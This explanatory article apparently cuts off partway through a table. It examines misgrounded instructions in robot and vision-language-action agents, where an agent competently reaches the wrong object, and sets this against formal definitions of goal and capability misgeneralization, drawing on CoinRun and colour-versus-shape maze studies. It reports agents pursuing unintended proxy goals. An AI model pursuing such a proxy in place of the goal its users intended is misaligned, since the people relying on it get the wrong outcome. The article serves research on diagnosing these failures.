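# Misgrounded instructions: when an agent told to reach "the red key" goes to the wrong object

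## How an instruction can lead an agent to the wrong object

Many robots and simulated agents follow instructions in ordinary language. An agent told to "pick up the red key" has to use those words and a camera view of the room to reach the right object. Sometimes it steers around the furniture and closes its gripper cleanly, but picks up something other than the red key. A *misgrounded instruction* is one that the agent carries out competently but on the wrong object. The error is most likely when colour, shape and position appear in combinations that were absent from training.

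### The agent and how it learns

Such an agent learns a policy, a function that maps its observations and the instruction to actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of robot policies, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]. Iₜ is the camera images at time t, ℓₜ the instruction, qₜ the robot's readings of its own body, and Aₜ a short run of future actions. The user's wishes enter this formula only through ℓₜ, and no separate term specifies the target.

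In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) used reward to train an agent to follow one-word instructions. The agent was placed in a virtual room with two objects, only one of which fitted the instruction. It received a reward of 1 for selecting that object and −1 for selecting the other. The 59 instruction words covered shapes, colours, surface patterns, and relative size and shade, and the reward indicated which object was right but not which property made it right. The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It learned once the researchers added side tasks, such as predicting the next image and predicting the instruction from the view.

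Robot arms more often learn from demonstrations. Each recording pairs images and actions with an instruction that states the task goal (*LA4VLA*, 2026), and training adjusts the policy to predict the recorded action from the image and the instruction. This leaves the same gap, because a recording of an arm moving to a red key doesn't show whether the key's color, shape or position on the table mattered to the person who gave the instruction.

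A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to movements. It usually starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. *RT-2* (2023), from Google DeepMind, combined this pretraining with robot data and, according to Kadam and Parsa, introduced the term VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as a VLA only if it generates the control commands itself, which excludes systems whose language model picks from ready-made skills. Web training includes images and text about keys of many colours, so the hope is that the robot will treat "red" and "key" as separate ideas. Tests are needed to show whether they stay separate through robot training.

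### Referents, percepts and the links between them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), reference is a relation between a representational token, such as a name, and an object or property. The *referent* of "the red key" is the object in the scene that the phrase picks out, and it depends on the scene as well as the words. For example, "the small bottle" and "the large bottle" can pick out the same bottle, depending on what stands beside it (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020, *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*).

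A *percept* is what the agent's sensory processing represents about an object, such as its colour, shape or position. It is separate from the referent, which is the object in the room, and it can be wrong or incomplete. *Grounding* is the learned link between words and the things in the scene they stand for. A trained network has to make that link through percepts, because it has no other access to those things.

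*Attribute binding* means representing which colour belongs to which shape when several objects are in view. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two codes to define how this differs from detecting the colours and shapes themselves. The feature code F records which features appear anywhere in the scene, and the object code O records which of the possible objects are present. O determines F, but different sets of objects can produce the same F.

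Take a room that holds either a red key and a blue ball or a blue key and a red ball, with even odds. Red, blue, key and ball are present either way, so F is identical in the two cases and O carries one bit. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in an internal representation Z as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

that is, how far knowing Z reduces the uncertainty H about which objects are present. If Z held only the feature code, the binding information in this example would be zero, and the agent could not tell whether the room contained a red key at all. Human vision slips in a similar way. The psychologist Anne Treisman's theory of attention predicts *illusory conjunctions*, in which a viewer perceives a red circle and a blue square as a blue circle and a red square, an example that *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) uses to explain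 errors in artificial systems.

*Systematic generalization* means handling new combinations of familiar parts. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) uses an example from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn: anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it. Even people are often not perfectly systematic, so the paper treats systematicity as a matter of degree. The usual test for an agent is a *held-out combination*, such as a red square for an agent that has seen only red circles and blue squares.

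### One instruction, four rules

Suppose that in every training room the red key is the only red object and the only key, and that it stands in the left half of the room with everything else on the right. An agent that always succeeds in these rooms when told to go to "the red key" may have learned any of these rules:

- the colour rule: go to the red thing;
- the shape rule: go to the key;
- the position rule: go left;
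- the conjunction rule: go to the thing that is both red and a key.

All four earn full reward and reproduce every demonstration, and no number of additional rooms of the same kind can favour one over another. The agent then enters a test room with a red ball on the left and a blue key and a red key on the right.

| Rule learned for "the red key" | Where it leads in training | Where it leads in the test room |
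|---|---|---|
| Colour | red key | red ball or red key |
| Shape | red key | blue key or red key |
| Position | red key | red ball |
| Conjunction | red key | red key |

In the test room, the colour and shape rules each fit two objects, so something else, perhaps which object is nearer, decides where the agent goes. One trip to the red key is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to look for both colour and shape. If ties are broken at random, an agent following the colour rule reaches the red key half the time, and makes ten correct choices in a row in about one of every thousand sets of ten trials. But ties may not be broken at random, so a careful tester also shuffles the objects' positions. A trip to the red ball fits both the colour rule and the position rule. Swapping the ball and the blue key distinguishes the two rules, because an agent following the position rule would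 then go to the blue key, while one following the colour rule would still go to a red object.

Hermann and colleagues cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for the point that any expression has limitless possible referents. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists several biases that psychologists have proposed would help children overcome this problem, such as assuming that a new word names a whole object rather than a part, that it names only one category of object, and that its meaning depends on an object's shape. Artificial learners also have biases, which may differ from children's and which determine the rule they learn when the training data fit more than one. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), an agent that had learned equal numbers of colour words and shape words tended to treat an unfamiliar word as a colour word.

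The obvious remedy is better training rooms, but a single room can leave gaps. In one room that Hermann and colleagues describe, the agent must pick a pink striped ladder from among a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. An agent that had learned only to "go to the pink thing", "go to the ladder" or "go to the pink striped thing" could choose the wrong object. But one that had learned to "go to the striped ladder" would still succeed, because the room contains no striped ladder in another colour. Another episode has to include one, and the number of such gaps grows with the number of attributes.

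Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found behaviour that fits the position rule in most of the VLAs they tested. In LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. Five of six VLAs then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training, although a different object was now there. The sixth, π₀.₅, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes and usually went to the old place as well. High scores in the original layout don't rule out this behaviour, because every rule looks right in that layout, as the middle column of the table above shows. Kadam and Parsa report that two VLAs, OpenVLA and π₀, exceed 90% on standard LIBERO but fall to 0% once objects move slightly from their training positions.

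The agent has met red keys before, so the red-key room is not a held-out combination. The key's location and the objects around it are new. An agent can also go wrong in the opposite situation, where training separated colour from shape but never showed the named colour on the named shape.

### Where the error can enter

Between hearing "the red key" and arriving somewhere, an agent has several things to get right, and each can fail in its own way:

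1. Reading the words. The agent loses the adjective and treats the phrase as "the key".
2. Detecting colours and shapes. In poor light, the blue key registers as red.
3. Binding them to objects. The agent registers red, blue, ball and key correctly, and assigns red to the blue key.
4. Matching the phrase to an object. Every percept is correct, but the agent has learned to link "the red key" with key shape alone.
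5. Choosing a target. The red key is the best match, and a habit of going to a familiar place overrides it.
6. Moving. The agent sets off for the red key and knocks it off the table.

Any of the first five can bring the agent to the blue key, so the destination alone doesn't show which one is at fault. The table of rules understates this problem because it leaves out errors in perception. An agent with the conjunction rule but faulty binding also ends up at the blue key.

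These steps are an analyst's breakdown, and an agent may not work through them as listed. In a modular pipeline, separate parts for language, detection, planning and movement pass explicit outputs to each other, so an engineer can look for most of the steps. An end-to-end policy is a single trained network, and it may not perform binding and matching as distinct operations, or in this order. Even so, one step can succeed in such a network while another fails. Zhang and colleagues moved an object and tracked the attention of π₀.₅ from the words naming the object to the image, which is roughly how heavily the network draws on each patch of the image when processing those words. The attention followed the object to its new place, while the arm mostly went to the old one. Attention is an indirect sign of a match, but this looks much more like a failure at step 5 than a failure to find the object.

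### Failures that look similar

An *ignored* instruction makes no difference to what the agent does. Moving an object cannot always expose this, because an arm that returns to the old place might be following either the familiar scene or a place it has tied to the words. An instruction swap, which keeps the scene fixed and changes the request, distinguishes the two. When Zhang and colleagues ran one, three models still went to the location of the scene's original task, which the paper calls a scene shortcut. The three models of the π family went to where the newly requested object had been in training, an instruction shortcut, though π₀.₅ did so only in most episodes. Only the instruction shortcut is misgrounding, because the words do steer the arm, but to the wrong thing.

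The same model can depend on both the scene and the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *When Vision Overrides Language* that π₀.₅ still completed 51.7% of ordinary LIBERO tasks with no instruction. If a scene has only ever appeared with one task, the model can largely infer the task from the scene.

An instruction is *ambiguous* if more than one object correctly fits it. "Go to the key" is ambiguous in the test room, so an agent that picks the blue key has made no mistake. "Go to the red key" is unambiguous there, but the agent's training was consistent with several meanings of the phrase, only one of which the speaker intends. To keep the two problems separate, Ruis and colleagues build every scene so that only one object fits the instruction.

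The remaining case is the *correct choice, badly executed*. Ruis and colleagues trained an agent on targets in every direction except the south-west, then tested it on targets to the south-west. It never produced a fully correct sequence of moves, although its attention was on the right square. Typically, it walked all the way west or south and failed to turn. Task success doesn't distinguish this failure from a wrong choice, so Fang and colleagues also report a *grounding rate*, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the instructed object, whether or not it completes the task. On one set of changed instructions, π₀ touched the right object in 70.9% of trials and completed the task in 34.4%. Contact is an imperfect measure of choice, though. On the same set, π₀ touched the object of the original task in 37.1% of trials. The two contact rates add up to more than 100%, so it touched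 both objects in some trials.

### Perception or goal

*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a VLA as trained to reach a goal state that the instruction specifies "implicitly". The task is complete when the world matches the intent of the words. This makes a misgrounded instruction hard to classify. Safety researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for an agent that stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. An agent that competently goes to the red ball instead of the red key seems to fit. But so does an agent that has the conjunction rule, misbinds the colours, and just as competently goes to a blue key that it represents as red. Most people would say that this second agent has the right goal but misperceives the key's colour.

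The colour-rule agent's error is harder to describe. The agent correctly represents the ball as a red ball and goes to it anyway. Its goal could be described as reaching red things, or as reaching whatever the user names, in which case it is mistaken about what "the red key" names. Nothing in π(Aₜ | oₜ) favours either description, because the policy contains no goal separate from the words and what training has attached to them.

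When a goal is given in words, tying a word to the wrong percept could be an error of perception or of goal, and which one it is affects what an engineer should try first. A better camera may help an agent that confuses red with blue, but it won't help one that has learned that "the red key" means anything red. That agent needs to train in rooms that contain red balls.

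## What the definitions of goal and capability failure say about a wrong referent

Researchers who study failures in new conditions distinguish goal misgeneralization from *capability misgeneralization*, in which the agent lacks the competence to achieve the intended goal. Two papers from 2022 turned this distinction into definitions that a tester can apply by watching the agent or retraining it slightly, without inspecting its network. An agent that goes to the red ball when told to reach the red key can be classified differently under different definitions, because it is unclear whether recognising a red key is part of the agent's competence or its goal.

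### Inferring a goal from the agent's path

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent trained on a reward R that then enters a changed environment. There it earns little of R but behaves as if it were maximising some other reward R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

The hard part is "behaves as if", since almost any behaviour maximises some reward. Their answer is to compare two explanations of the agent's recorded path, or trajectory, τ. On one explanation the path comes from a goal-directed agent, which pursues an objective. On the other it comes from a *device*, which turns what it senses into actions by a fixed rule and pursues nothing. The tester doesn't know which objective or which rule is at work, so each explanation averages over a list of candidates:

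p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

η is the weight that the tester gives each candidate beforehand. Under Definition 2.1 of the paper, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, averaged over the paths it takes in the test environment, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). A common choice makes p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so paths with more reward are much more likely but mistakes remain possible.

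For example, in a simplified version of the test room, the agent chooses among a red key, a red ball and a blue key. The three candidate objectives, one for each object, have equal weights. Each objective gives a reward of 3 for its object and 0 for the others, so an agent pursuing the ball reaches it with probability e³/(e³ + 2), or about 0.909, and each of the other two with probability 0.045. The only device on the list picks an object at random.

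Suppose the user asks for the red key and the agent goes to the red ball once. The random device does this with probability 1/3. The goal-directed explanation gives the same probability, (0.909 + 0.045 + 0.045)/3, which is 1/3 before rounding, so the trip is no evidence that the agent has a goal. If the agent does have one, the trip raises the probability that it is pursuing the ball from 1/3 to 0.909.

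Now suppose that it goes to the red ball five times in a row. If its objective stays the same throughout, then

p_agt = (0.909⁵ + 0.045⁵ + 0.045⁵)/3 ≈ 0.21

p_dev = (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.004.

The goal-directed explanation is now about 50 times as likely as the random device. The agent has also received no reward, because the user wanted the key. Both conditions of the definition therefore hold.

This verdict depends heavily on what the two lists contain. If the ball stood on the left all five times, a device that always goes left explains the trips perfectly. Adding three devices, one for each place, and giving all four equal weight raises p_dev to about 0.25, which is above 0.21, so the same five trips no longer count as goal misgeneralization. If the tester had moved the ball between trips and the agent had still found it every time, none of the three new devices would explain the trips, and p_dev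 would fall to 0.001.

The list of objectives matters just as much. An agent that follows the colour rule might go to the ball three times and the red key twice. With one objective per object, p_agt is about 0.0005, well below the random device's 0.004, so the agent looks as if it has no goal. Adding a fourth objective, which gives a reward of 3 for anything red, raises p_agt to about 0.007, and the agent then looks as if it has a goal. A tester who hasn't thought of "anything red" as a possible goal would miss it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful set of weights over objectives is generally hard, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

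They did compute both quantities for scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid. One kind of path went straight to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that it came from a goal-directed agent. Another kind moved at random unless it reached a memorised route, and its probability was 0.067. Paths that correctly followed the goal to a new square also got 0.9999, so only the low reward distinguishes goal misgeneralization from success. The grid's state consists of the agent's and goal's coordinates, so the check never involves mistaking one object for another.

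### Asking what the agent could have done

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that applies to any learning system, including robot arms that learn from demonstrations. It has three conditions, all of which concern the test setting:

- the model's capabilities include those necessary to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
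- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well without further tuning. The model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a developer can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training data. Shah and colleagues call this definition of capability provisional and hope for a better one.

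They add the capability condition to Langosco and colleagues' definition. Without it, an agent that could never have achieved the intended goal might still count as having the wrong goal.

Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world, which has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, a partner bot often visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent is rewarded only for its own visits, but following the partner is a good way to earn that reward, and it learns to do so. The researchers then changed the conditions in two ways:

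- They flipped the agent's view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they classify as a capability failure.
- They replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and did far worse than an agent acting at random. This is a goal failure.

The agent received its past reward as an input, so it had evidence that something was wrong. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) add in a blog post about the work, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, that they had not designed this example to produce the failure.

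The contrast works well because the two behaviours look so different, but an agent with a disturbed view doesn't always get stuck. If a camera fault swapped red and blue in every image, an agent with the conjunction rule would go straight to the blue key every time and earn nothing. This would count as a goal failure under Definition 2.1, even though the camera was at fault. It would probably also count as one under the definition of Shah and colleagues, since a few examples should be enough to teach the network that the colours have been swapped.

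### Is recognising a red key a capability?

Applying the tuning test to the red key requires deciding which capabilities are "necessary to achieve the intended goal". If these are only moving around the room, avoiding furniture and closing the gripper, any agent that arrives cleanly at the wrong object has them, so every misgrounded instruction is a goal failure. If they include telling a red key from a red ball and a blue key, the classification depends on whether the agent can do that or could quickly learn to.

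The wider reading fits the wording better, because no agent can reliably reach the red key without being able to pick it out. It also fits a toy example in the paper's appendix, in which an assistant books flights using three features: the price, the number of stops and whether any flight is at night. The assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because a developer can make it do so by changing the weights on these features. But it is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for them. By the same reasoning, an agent that detects colour but not shape is incapable of reaching the red key when a red ball is present, so going to the ball is a capability failure even if the agent moves there smoothly.

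Another appendix of the same paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. A system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues suggest that one can interpret this as a goal of detecting rulers, and they list the capability as "image feature detection". A classifier only interprets images, so they are describing a perceptual error as a goal failure. The two appendices are compatible if the classifier could quickly learn to use features of the lesion itself, but its general ability to detect image features doesn't show that it could.

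The table applies both definitions to four agents that a user has asked for the red key. It assumes that each agent has made enough trips to rule out chance, and that the list of objectives includes whatever the agent is pursuing.

| Agent | Where it goes | Definition of Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues, if capability means movement only | Shah and colleagues, if it includes recognising a red key |
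|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the position rule and sees all three objects correctly | red ball | goal failure | goal failure | goal failure |
| Follows the colour rule and registers shape but doesn't use it | red ball | goal failure | goal failure | goal failure |
| Follows the colour rule because its vision doesn't register shape | red ball | goal failure | goal failure | capability failure |
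| Follows the conjunction rule but assigns red to the blue key | blue key | goal failure | goal failure | capability failure, unless a little tuning corrects the binding |

The two colour-rule agents behave identically in the test room, so more trips there wouldn't distinguish them, but tuning might. If a few episodes with red balls correct one agent while the other needs thousands, the first was probably already registering shape. But there is no sharp line between quick and slow correction, and the extra episodes may teach the agent to detect a difference that it couldn't detect before.

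Langosco and colleagues introduce goal failure with an example that involves perception. An agent that learned to collect a coin at a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere, so it competently goes to the wrong position. Their definition allows this because it has no condition about recognition. But they say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Knowing what a coin looks like doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is part of both understanding a reward for collecting coins and seeing what is in the room.

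The tuning test comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper about Codex, a model that writes computer programs. The paper proposes that a model is misaligned with its user's intent if it produces B when the user would prefer A, provided that it can both produce A and distinguish situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. For the robot, A is going to the red key and B is going to the red ball. To count as misaligned when it goes to the ball, the robot must be able to reach the key and to tell a request for the key from a request for the ball. An agent that cannot distinguish the words "key" and "ball" fails the second requirement even if its vision is perfect.

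The same paper describes a way to establish a capability without any tuning, which is to check whether the model can do another task that requires it. A robot that reliably goes to "the red ball" when a red key is also present, wherever the two objects stand, must be able to tell them apart somehow. If it then goes to the ball when asked for the red key, poor vision is a much less plausible explanation, though still a possible one, because an unfamiliar scene can disrupt an ability that works elsewhere. The Codex researchers considered whether unusual prompts had disrupted their model in a similar way. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because the training data contained plenty of poor code like the code in their prompts. This reasoning is harder to apply to a robot in a new arrangement of objects, because it often has no comparable experience.

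### When the goal is given in words

In the coin experiment, the intended goal is the same in every episode. An instructed agent gets its goal from the user, and that goal can change between episodes, so the agent has to learn a map from the instruction and the scene to a target. A misgrounded instruction is a failure of this map, which may be right for some instructions and wrong for others.

Consider one scene with three objects and three instructions: "the red key", "the red ball" and "the blue key". Each instruction could lead to any of the objects, so there are 3³ = 27 possible maps, and only one is correct. Suppose that repeated trips show that "the red key" leads to the ball. This still leaves nine maps:

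- In one, the other two instructions lead to the right objects, so the agent has a problem with a single phrase.
- In another, every instruction leads to the ball, so the agent is ignoring the words.
- In a third, "the red ball" leads to the red key and "the blue key" to the blue key, so the agent has exchanged two meanings.

In a test with one instruction, all three agents would have the same behavioural objective, reaching the red ball. The tester needs to swap instructions to distinguish them.

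We can stretch Definition 2.1 to cover this case by treating the instruction as part of the environment's state. The intended objective R then rewards the agent for reaching whatever the instruction names, while a rival objective R′ might reward it for reaching anything of the colour the instruction mentions. An agent that follows R′ for every instruction has one stable objective. This works formally, but it doesn't settle whether the agent misunderstands "key" or understands the word and pursues colour anyway, because R′ is the same in both cases.

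The instruction "the red key" specifies both the colour and the shape of the target, whereas a fixed reward can leave open which of them matters. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They call its choice of the gem goal misgeneralization if it was meant to collect lines, but the reward alone doesn't establish whether it was.

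The scene can still influence the agent's choice in ways the user doesn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents in a simple environment where they could specify only some goals explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice was often inexplicable. The researchers tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment act as a hidden instruction. If something similar happens in robots, one with several available goals could go to the red ball because of a detail of the room that nobody thought of as part of the request.

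Some systems write down the goal they derive from an instruction. *Generate-then-Rank* (2026) is about *goal interpretation*, the translation of an instruction into a formal goal that a planner can execute. In the benchmark it uses, a language model receives a household scene and an instruction and has to produce the required object states, relations between objects, and actions. Any mistake carries over to all later planning and movement. If such a system writes down "red ball" when the user asked for the red key, an engineer can easily see that the planner was competent but had the wrong goal. The engineer still has to find out whether the language model misinterpreted the instruction or received a wrong description of the scene.

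An end-to-end policy has no written goal to check, so researchers need other ways to separate the choice of target from the movement. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes tests that do this on the VLA π₀.₅. The researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly, while leaving the instruction unchanged. In all nine tests, the arm followed the wrong object, the one now near the requested object's old place, to its shifted position. When the researchers moved the requested object by 10 cm without a swap, the arm followed that too. The arm was therefore using vision to track an object, not just replaying a memorised movement. On the narrow reading of capability, following the wrong object is a clear goal failure. On the wide reading, the tests don't settle whether it is one, because the arm could track an object without knowing what it is.

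Two other papers, like the grounding rate, score the choice of object separately from the execution. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) records whether a robot makes a committed approach to an object separately from whether it finishes the task. *RoboFollow* (2026) uses an "Intent Score", which fell for every model when the researchers changed familiar conditions, so poor execution can't explain the whole decline in performance. In its small real-robot trial, π₀.₅ succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on instructions from its training and 6 of 40 on new ones. The new instructions also involved a different mix of picking and stacking, so the success rates alone don't show how much of the drop came from choosing the wrong object.

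These scores are probably more useful to an engineer than the label "goal failure" or "capability failure", because nobody has to decide what counts as a capability. But they don't show which step led to the wrong object.

### Later definitions

Work since 2025 has both loosened and tightened the 2022 definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as an AI system drawing "general but incorrect lessons" from its training inputs. This description has no capability condition, so all four agents in the table could qualify. The agent from Ruis and colleagues that attended to the right square but had never learned to walk south-west could arguably qualify too. The description is adequate for a general introduction, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of wrong referent from another.

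*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical test. The researchers train agents in environments where a *proxy goal*, an easier substitute, usually coincides with the true one. Before blaming low reward on the goal, they check that the agent performs well in levels where the two goals coincide and scores well on the proxy in levels where they differ. For the red key, this means checking that the agent succeeds in rooms with no other red object, then counting how often it reaches any red object in rooms that also contain a red ball. These checks are easy to run and rule out general incompetence, but not poor vision, because an agent that cannot perceive shape would pass both.

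*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the distinction for agents that set their own targets. Goal misgeneralization concerns whether the targets are valid, and capability misgeneralization concerns whether the agent can reach them. The two are hard to separate cleanly because evaluating a target also takes capability, since the agent has to understand whether and how it could get there. The paper's point is about reachability, but it seems to apply equally to whether a target is the right object. An agent cannot reject the red ball as "not a key" unless it can recognise keys.

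The most formal of the newer definitions comes from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a paper about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals in all the training conditions. An agent goal misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the intended goal in training, but in new conditions is optimal for some other goal and does very badly on the intended one. They prove that if training in an ambiguous environment may produce any of the optimal agents, and the other goal diverges enough from the intended one, then training may produce an agent that goal misgeneralizes.

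"Enough" means that in some new condition, *every* policy that is best for the other goal does very badly on the intended goal. The position rule meets this requirement in the test room, where going left always leads to the red ball. The colour rule doesn't, because going to the red key satisfies it just as well as going to the ball. An agent that follows the colour rule and happens to choose the ball still counts as a case of goal misgeneralization under the definition, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the failure will appear in this room. The guarantee would hold if reward fell with time and the ball were much nearer than the key.

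The definition requires optimal behaviour in training, so it fits real robots poorly. In the *RoboFollow* trial, for example, π₀.₅ succeeded in half its attempts on familiar instructions.

The framework also makes two assumptions that matter for a wrong referent. The first is that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. If the key's colour counts as an observation, this excludes an agent that represents the blue key as red. If the agent observes only the camera's pixels, it has to infer the colour and can get it wrong. The second assumption is that every question refers unambiguously to something in a language the developers and the agent share. This would mean that "the red key" already refers to the same object for a robot as for its user. Friedl and colleagues leave the problem of reference to future work.

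## Agents made to choose between colour, shape and position

To find out which rule an agent has learned, researchers train it with two cues that always occur together, then test it with the cues on different objects. For example, an agent trained to reach red keys might have to choose between a red ball and a blue key. Either choice is consistent with its training if the only red object there was always the only key, because following colour and following shape would have led to the same behaviour.

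### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used this design to make an agent choose between an object and a position. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes, but in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a study of agents that can ask for help, uses the same game and shows an agent jumping over a coin in the middle of a level and continuing right.

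An agent that runs to the end of a level could be heading for the wall or just going right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". But the agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward and guides training, and the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The estimate showed no discernible change when a coin was visible. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin from the one learned by the component that chooses actions.

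Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level didn't ignore it entirely. They touched it somewhat more often than the researchers calculated an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation helped further. These levels matter because they are the only ones in which running right and reaching the coin can earn different rewards. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game, the researchers trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

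*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how many of these revealing levels an agent needs by varying their share of training from 0.001% to 10% in three simple maze games. With standard training, agents needed about 10% when the cheese usually lay in a corner and in a game of collecting keys and opening chests, but only about 1% when the cheese usually lay on a dish. A 2% threshold therefore does not apply generally, and an engineer cannot assume that a few rooms with a second red object will teach a robot what "the red key" means.

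The paper also proves why rare levels can fail to correct an agent. Suppose the total reward in any level is between 0 and 1, and the true goal can be told apart from the substitute in a share α of levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute then loses at most α in average reward. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this one when α ≤ ε. At α = 0.02, for example, ignoring the coin lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.02. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible, not which of the nearly optimal agents training will produce.

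A different training method helps by concentrating on levels where the agent earns much less reward than it could. In most experiments, versions of this method worked even when revealing levels were too rare for standard training to work. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse because it estimated the achievable reward poorly.

### A yellow gem or a red line

To compare colour with shape without position as a cue, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 82% to 94%.

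The agent's apparently clear preference for colour may have come partly from poor visibility. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent often couldn't see the line. The game drew each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank the image to 64 by 64 for the agent, which left each square two or three pixels wide in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

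A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference between the objects. It goes to the visible one when it can see only one, and is equally likely to reach either when it can see both or neither. It then reaches the gem in

½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 65%

of mazes, whether or not the two objects tend to vanish together. Poor visibility could thus make an indifferent agent look as if it preferred colour, but on these assumptions it doesn't account for the whole 89%.

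Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the game in which both objects were always visible. They redrew the objects in pure colours, kept every maze at 5 by 5 squares, and removed dead ends so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

Training now took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. The researchers trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. For most conditions they trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, which determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Each agent faced the same 1,000 test mazes. The researchers recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took, because a competent agent needs about 4 steps and one that moves at random needs about 96.

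Even an agent with a complete preference for one object will sometimes step on the other on its way. To measure this, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treat reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference. This baseline doesn't apply to the original 89%, which came from mazes of other sizes and excluded the forced crossings.

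Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference and still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Changing the line's colour had apparently shifted the preference from colour to shape.

### The colour-channel explanation

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this reversal to the format of the images. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and it gets the same reward either way.

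The table shows what should happen on a black background if an agent uses only one of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose the explanation for the green line, and the predictions for the red line follow from the same reasoning.

| Channel the agent uses | Yellow gem or green line | Yellow gem or red line |
|---|---|---|
| Green | sees both and goes to the line | sees only the gem and goes to it |
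| Red | sees only the gem and goes to it | sees both and goes to the line |

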